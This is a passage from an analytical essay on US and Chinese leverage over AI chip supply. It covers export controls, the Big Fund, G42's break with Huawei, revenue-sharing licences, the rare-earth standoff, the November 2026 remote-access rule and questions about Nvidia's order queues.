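Without a promise, the country prepares because doing so leaves it with 55 instead of 40, and the supplier gets only 30. If the country believes the promise, preparing is no longer worthwhile and both sides do better.

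Washington would have trouble making such a promise to China because it has changed its rules on Nvidia's chips so often. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that the United States eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. A company that expects this will keep preparing for the next ban even while it can buy American chips.

### Chinese chipmaking before and after the controls

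China was trying to make its own chips long before October 2022. The "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 set targets for self-reliance in semiconductors, and a state investment fund known as the Big Fund was already paying for new factories.

| Date | US action | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | – | Big Fund raises about 139 billion yuan; government publishes "Made in China 2025" |
| 2017 | – | CXMT starts with 24 billion yuan in capital |
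| October 2018 | – | Huawei announces the Ascend 910 |
| 2019 | Restrictions on sales to Huawei (May) | Second phase of the Big Fund, 204 billion yuan (October) |
| 2022 | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines (October) | Analysts identify a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC (July) |
| 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory (December) | Third phase of the Big Fund, 344 billion yuan (May) |

The phases of the Big Fund came five years apart, so the controls probably had little effect on their timing. The controls may have had more effect on their size, since the second phase was 47% larger than the first and the third was 69% larger than the second. The fund might have grown without the controls, but perhaps by less.

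CXMT's output provides a rough test of whether the memory controls sped up a rival supplier. Geopolitical Monitor reports that the company made 270,000 wafers a month in 2025, 68% more than the year before and 13 times as many as in 2020. These figures imply average growth of about 67% a year from 2020 to 2024, so CXMT grew about as fast in the year after the controls as it had before them. The controls could still have helped, because fast growth usually gets harder as a company gets larger. New factories also take more than a year to build, so some of the effect may not yet show in output.

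Older types of chip offer a comparison, because China could still buy most of them abroad. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and reached about half of the world total, so rapid growth did not require a ban. But CSIS says that Chinese buyers chose domestic chips partly to hedge against future controls, and partly because of government pressure and the chips' growing competitiveness. Fear of a cut-off can therefore help domestic suppliers even when no cut-off has happened.

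In advanced chips, extra money has bought less progress. SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips, a generation TSMC introduced in 2018, before the October 2022 controls. In December 2025, McGuire described it as still stuck at that level. Huang told Patel that Chinese factories would move beyond 7 nanometres, and that better chip designs and networking mattered more. Huawei's AI chip revenue is on course to rise by 60% in 2026, but that is weak evidence of acceleration, since Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026 and little of that growth came from China.

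### What Chinese companies told investors

Companies' statements about their own decisions provide more direct evidence. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) used language models to analyze financial analysts' reports and companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. For each relevant document, the models answered about 55 questions, such as whether the company was increasing its research because of export controls. They were instructed to answer yes only if the document explicitly gave the controls as the reason.

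Companies in the targeted countries accounted for essentially all of the increase in research and investment. Rigol, a Chinese maker of electronic measuring instruments, told investors in September 2023 that foreign export controls were holding its industry back and that it needed more research, production and acquisitions.

*Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2026), an updated study drawing on about 1.2 million documents, found that being a target of export controls made a Chinese company about 33 percentage points more likely to report increasing its research, after allowing for industry and date. For companies elsewhere, the effect was 3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Discussion* (Pflueger, 2026) presented results from a larger sample, with effects of about 37 points for Chinese companies and 18 for others. So companies outside China may respond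 in the same way, though less strongly.

*Geoeconomic Pressure* (Maggiori 2026) sorts companies' motives for this research into building the blocked technology, redesigning products to avoid blocked inputs, and winning customers who want Chinese suppliers. Companies with the last motive benefit from the guaranteed demand that Huang warned about.

The study is good evidence that controls led Chinese companies to do more research, or at least to say they did. Executives might exaggerate to please Beijing, but Clayton and colleagues found similar patterns in reports by outside analysts. It is harder to attribute a company's decision to one cause. For example, the models classified SMIC as increasing its investment because of export controls, based on a February 2022 call. In that call, SMIC mentioned US restrictions but also customer demand and supply shortages, which gave chipmakers worldwide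 a reason to expand.

The study also records only whether research went up, not by how much or whether it worked. Its earnings-call data leave out Huawei, which is not publicly traded. Xiong and Chen found in *Has US-led blockade accelerated China's technical self-reliance?* that patenting by Chinese high-tech companies surged under the controls, but the companies' financial returns and technical independence remained limited.

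### Beijing's limits on American chips

If American controls were the main reason Chinese companies bought domestic chips, demand for those chips should have weakened when Washington allowed better imports. But Beijing limited those imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and several large internet companies got only about 10,000 chips each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

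Beijing also restricted the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. That weakens McGuire's view that China refused the H20 as a tactic to get a better chip. Beijing may have been holding out for a Blackwell chip, but protecting domestic chipmakers is now the simpler explanation.

Beijing kept imported chips from AI companies that badly needed them, which also counts against a strong version of the sold-out argument. If imports did Huawei no harm, Beijing had little commercial reason to do this. It may have worried about Huawei's future sales and software, or about the security risk of relying on American chips.

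Earlier controls may have sped up China's chip programme by leading Beijing to distrust American supply, even if selling more chips now would not slow it down. Huang told Patel that the damage had "already happened", though he thought it was not too late to change course. But if Beijing reserves much of the market for domestic chips, Washington cannot win that share back just by granting licences.

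### How soon the effects would appear

Withholding chips could weaken a buyer now but help rival suppliers catch up sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that China would become self-sufficient in advanced chips in 2035 if American companies kept selling to it, and in 2031 if they stopped. Stopping sales would leave Chinese companies short of computing power until 2031, but the United States would then lose sales and leverage it could have had until 2035. If China would become self-sufficient in 2031 either way, the United States would not lose any of that later leverage by stopping sales.

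Patel argued that the next few years matter most, because AI models are becoming capable of serious cyberattacks and American companies need time to fix their software first. On that view, a stronger Huawei in 2031 is an acceptable consequence of withholding chips. Huang was thinking of a longer contest, in which countries may keep the chip platform they adopt for many years, so losing China's developers could hurt the United States more than a temporary lead in computing power would help it.

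Chen told Global Times that China's existing H20s and H200s could support companies' current operations for another 6 to 12 months, but that companies would have more difficulty when they needed larger clusters to train new models. The shortage should therefore become more serious during 2027. If the November 2026 restrictions led a Chinese company to build a new factory, and this took about three years, its first chips would arrive around the end of 2029. If Chinese factories match three million H200s in 2028 or 2029, as in McGuire's timetable, most of the advantage from buying those chips would be gone before the new factory opened.

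## What sellers and governments have gained by using their position

A supplier whose rivals will catch up in a few years can still use its position until then. For AI chips, the US government is usually best placed to make a threat, because its export rules cover chips made and sold entirely outside the United States.

### How US law reaches a chip from Taiwan

Suppose TSMC makes an accelerator in Taiwan, a Taiwanese company builds it into a server, and the server goes to Malaysia. The seller can still need an American licence under the foreign direct product rule, even though the server never enters the United States. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory that depends on equipment made with such technology or software. Nearly every advanced fab uses machines from the American companies Applied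 Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so the rule covers nearly all top-end accelerators, whoever designs them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule still applies worldwide, even though Washington has formally repealed most of the Biden administration's three-tier framework.

In 2020 the US government barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. The rule works through leverage, because a foreign company that breaks it risks losing its American machines, spare parts and software. Huawei provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue, but TSMC stopped taking its orders in May and stopped shipping in September. Losing American equipment would have hurt TSMC far more than losing Huawei, and other customers soon took the capacity Huawei had used.

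Washington also restricts exports based on who owns the buyer. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed in May. Hogan Lovells (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023. The requirement did not cover rented chips. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

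### Several vetoes over one chip

ASML, TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia can each disrupt production of Nvidia's accelerators. If TSMC stopped packaging them, shipments would end about eight weeks later. A cutoff by ASML would take much longer to have an effect, because a fab can keep using the EUV machines it already owns, although it needs ASML's parts and engineers to maintain them. No single memory maker could stop production entirely, but when all three have sold out, losing any one of them would reduce the number of accelerators.

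A threat to withhold supply needs only one company or government to work, but a promise of supply depends on all of them. After American pressure in 2019, the Dutch government kept ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China, which has never received one. Washington has found it harder to get its allies to restrict older equipment. Bills in the US Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

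The companies in the chain also have to divide the profit. Akimitsu cites the economist Joseph Spengler, who showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolists produces less and charges more than one company that owns every step. Take a chip that costs $20,000 to make. Buyers want 80 at that price and one fewer for every $1,000 added. If n monopolists sell to one another in turn, and each sets its price before the next, the number of chips sold is

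Q = 80 ÷ 2ⁿ

| Monopolists | Chips sold | Final price | First seller's profit | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $60,000 | $1.6 million | – | – | $1.6 million |
| 2 | 20 | $80,000 | $0.8 million | $0.4 million | – | $1.2 million |
| 3 | 10 | $90,000 | $0.4 million | $0.2 million | $0.1 million | $0.7 million |

Each company adds a markup without considering the sales that the others lose. Buyers pay more than they would to a single owner, and the three monopolists together earn less than half of what that owner would.

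The chain of suppliers does less damage in a shortage. If the factories can make only ten chips, even a single owner of the whole chain would sell them for $90,000 each and make a profit of $0.7 million. The companies can then compete only over how to divide that profit, and late in 2026 the memory makers were getting a good share of it. Long-term contracts can also avoid the problem by fixing quantity and price together.

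Akimitsu argues that for many inputs early in the supply chain, the main danger is losing the input, not paying more for it. If a material makes up 0.1% of a product's cost, tripling its price makes the product only 0.2% more expensive to make, but production stops if the material becomes unavailable. Competition authorities can do little about this because many suppliers are foreign companies or controlled by foreign governments.

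### G42 gives up Chinese hardware

The clearest case of leverage over a buyer involves G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In 2023 the US government began requiring licences for advanced chips going to some Middle Eastern countries, and US officials pressed G42 to cut its Chinese ties.

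In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. G42 sold its shares in Chinese companies soon afterwards. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments.

Washington had made a specific demand, and G42's chief executive explained the concession as a choice between the United States and China. G42 also gave up less by complying than it stood to lose by refusing, since Huawei could not supply anything close to Nvidia's best chips in quantity. But G42 had reasons besides chips to agree, because it also wanted Microsoft's money and technology, and the Emirates depend on the United States for military support.

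The US government did not reward G42 by authorising a large direct sale, of up to 35,000 GB300s, until November 2025. By then it had asked for more. Under an agreement announced in May 2025, the Emirates would finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those they built at home. This was a smaller concession than it might seem, because a wealthy state looking for investments may have wanted to own American data centres anyway.

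### Charging Nvidia for a licence

In August 2025 the US government used its position against two American sellers, Nvidia and AMD, which agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, including Nvidia's H20, in return for export licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

Nvidia had good reason to accept because it had already written off much of its H20 stock, so it would keep most of the revenue as profit even after paying the U.S. government 15%. But Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, of which the U.S. government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

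The arrangement also had legal problems. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. For the H200, AsiaOne reports, the administration used a 25% tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and would not normally pass through the United States, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment in the United States.

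Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full amount, it raised about $600 million. The US government gained this revenue from Nvidia and perhaps its customers, but it won no concessions from China's government.

### Chips for rare earths

China can make similar threats with rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. Akimitsu gives rare-earth processing a concentration index of 8,100, which corresponds to a Chinese share of about 90%. In 2025 the US and Chinese governments repeatedly restricted supplies to each other and then backed down.

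| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs sharply and restricts the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them |
| May 2025 | Restricts chip-design software | Issues few licences, and some foreign carmakers cut production |
| June–July 2025 | Lifts the software restrictions and agrees to allow H20 sales | Approves more exports of magnets |
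| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to companies that listed firms own | Announces much broader rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the blacklist extension for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year |

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said resuming H20 sales to China was part of the deal on magnets. Sacks defended the sales as a way to hold back Huawei, and Huang had been lobbying for them. All three factors may have mattered, but Lutnick's explanation fits the timing best.

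The November exchange was more direct. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) halted a rule only six weeks old. The suspension ran from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended its October controls for almost the same period.

Both governments got relief mainly from restrictions that the other had just introduced. Each could hurt the other enough to undo a new restriction but not enough to win a large concession. China did slightly better, since it also recovered access to the H20, but it did not get Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Washington did not get China to give up its licensing system for rare earths.

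### Licences for chips that Beijing kept out

Trump allowed the H200 sales after meeting Xi Jinping and after months of lobbying by Huang, so the licences may have been a concession to China as much as an attempt to influence it. But Washington attached conditions in its January 2026 rule. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and exports may not delay any American order. The Chinese buyer also has to screen its customers, and the exporter has to list remote users based in China and several other countries.

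Most of these conditions protect American supply and security, and they require very little of the Chinese government. Sacks had hoped that sales would hold back Huawei, but that depended on large numbers of chips reaching Chinese companies.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). A congressional committee released the records, which list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Some H200s later reached mainland China, but Beijing held up the 600,000 in Hong Kong.

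Beijing was selective in refusing imports of Nvidia's H200. In July, officials told companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference, according to a report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Total approvals could come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The distinction between training and inference makes sense if Beijing wanted to protect Huawei's sales, because Huawei's chips are a much closer substitute for the H200 in inference.

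The policy was expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also turned to weaker chips, ordering more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Chinese companies still wanted American chips, and Beijing accepted the cost to them to limit what Washington could later threaten to take away.

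### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Commerce Department issued its 16 November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI but covers the same accelerators as earlier rules.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The licence requirements take effect |
| 21 December 2026 | The grace period for shipments already on their way ends |
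| 19 January 2027 | The public comment period ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese customers need a licence to continue |

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under US arms embargoes. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of arithmetic capacity. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or about 86 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which is slightly more than one rack. A small Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a modest service, but one rack is too little to train a leading model.

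Operators cannot get around the limit by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers a chip bought for another purpose if its owner later uses it to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the buyer is a company based in the United States. The Commerce Department considers the risk of smuggling through these countries higher than normal. The same rule makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

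**Denial and leverage.** The rule aims to deny Chinese AI companies the use of American chips, and it offers neither them nor Beijing anything in return for a concession. It will "undermine the ability" of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on those chips, according to a passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

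The rule works as leverage over data centres in other countries. An operator that keeps serving large Chinese customers after February without a licence will "face future export restrictions". Complying is the obvious choice for an operator with many other customers and no good alternative to Nvidia. A Malaysian data centre built for ByteDance would lose much more by dropping that customer.

Washington could later turn the denial into leverage over China by offering to relax the rule. There are simpler explanations for the rule's timing than Trump wanting something to bargain with, although he left for Asia on the day of the announcement and expected to meet Xi. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. Huang had resigned days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed,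 a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Congress had also been pressing for a rule on remote access, and the House had already passed a bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Trump suggested that Lutnick's Commerce Department may have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, China's ability to retaliate had protected its access to chips, at least for a while.

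The day after the announcement, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Beijing's import limits, political pressure in Washington, or both could explain the decision. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

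The halt cost Nvidia little, because the Hopper sales had provided about 2% of its revenue in the quarter and its other customers wanted more chips than it could supply. This was not leverage either, since Nvidia demanded nothing of the Chinese buyers. Kok and colleagues report that the board reinstated Huang on 23 November but also set up a committee on national security risks and export compliance. A quick return to the Chinese market therefore seems unlikely.

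Tencent warned investors of slower model development, and Alibaba warned of smaller data-centre plans. Neither offered Washington a concession, and Washington had not asked for one, which fits a policy of denying them chips. ABC News reports that Alibaba had just increased its quarterly capital spending by 60%, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion). It therefore has the money to build elsewhere but may not find the chips.

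The leverage over data centres appeared to work quickly. The loan for ByteDance's Malaysian site was paused and the server deliveries were suspended months before the February deadline. A lender has to consider whether a data centre will still have its main customer in several years, so the threat can stop a project before Washington refuses any licence.

### Whether chipmakers have used their own queues

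A chipmaker that cannot fill every order could punish customers who buy from a rival by moving them down the queue. In 2024 the US Justice Department began to examine whether Nvidia had done this. Investigators reportedly asked whether it had threatened to delay the orders of customers who bought chips from AMD or Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. DoJ launches Nvidia antitrust investigation*. Capital Brief's *Nvidia faces US DOJ probe over complaints from rivals* reports that employees of some Nvidia customers feared higher prices or smaller deliveries if they also bought from AMD.

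Customers also often felt pressure to buy Nvidia's networking products to secure its AI chips, said Jim Keller, who runs the rival chip company Tenstorrent, though he thought the practice was legal (Fortune, 2024). An industry analyst told the magazine that proving it illegal would be difficult. Chipmakers have always rationed scarce products through agreements made in advance, and nobody had accused Nvidia of breaking one. Nvidia replied that it "wins on merit" and follows all laws, according to Fortune.

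Hess reports that the investigation was still open in October 2026, and no authority has published proof that Nvidia used its queue in this way. The lack of published proof is weak evidence of innocence, because a customer that gives in to a threat has no reason to talk about it while it still needs chips. Customers' fear could also have affected their purchases even if Nvidia never threatened anyone.

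A better-documented case comes from smartphones. In 2020 Broadcom wanted Samsung to sign a long-term contract for wireless components that Samsung could not easily buy elsewhere, as rivals were starting to compete to supply some of them. South Korea's competition authority found that Broadcom had stopped approving Samsung's orders, shipping parts and providing technical support. Samsung signed, and agreed to buy at least $760 million of components a year for three years or pay the difference. In 2023 the authority fined Broadcom 19.1 billion won, about $14 million.

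Broadcom made a specific demand and withheld supply until Samsung accepted it. Broadcom gained a guaranteed customer for products that were about to face more competition, which it could not have gained by raising prices. Its fine was less than 2% of the minimum Samsung had agreed to buy in one year.

### What buyers can threaten in return

China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips. Akimitsu's concentration index for gallium production is close to 9,800, which implies that China's share is about 99%. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned gallium exports to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of the trade truce.

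The ban did not make Washington drop the memory controls. Companies use gallium in small amounts, and some could draw on stocks or buy it through other countries. The threat should also weaken over time. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ore, which many countries have, so Akimitsu attributes China's position to its processing plants rather than its geology. Other governments can fund their own plants, though these would take years to build. Rare earths gave China much stronger leverage in 2025 because carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks.

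Beijing can also use access to the Chinese market against a supplier, by refusing to buy its products or by investigating it. Chinese regulators opened an antitrust case against Nvidia in December 2024 over commitments the company had made when it bought Mellanox. They announced a preliminary finding against it in September 2025, during trade talks with Washington. But China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H200 chips during the shortage frustrated Washington's plans more than it hurt Nvidia's profits.

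The largest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They and other hyperscalers provided 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Nvidia would be in serious trouble if the five jointly refused to buy its chips, but competition law makes such an agreement very risky. If only one stopped buying, Nvidia could sell the chips to other customers already waiting for them.

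All of them except Oracle also design their own accelerators, which gives them bargaining power even before they switch. Patel, Xie and Nishball argued in 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia systems because it could credibly switch to Google's TPUs, even though it was not yet using them.

A cloud company can threaten to switch to its own chips, but it can switch only as fast as it can get them made, and Nvidia has already reserved much of the packaging capacity and memory those chips would need.
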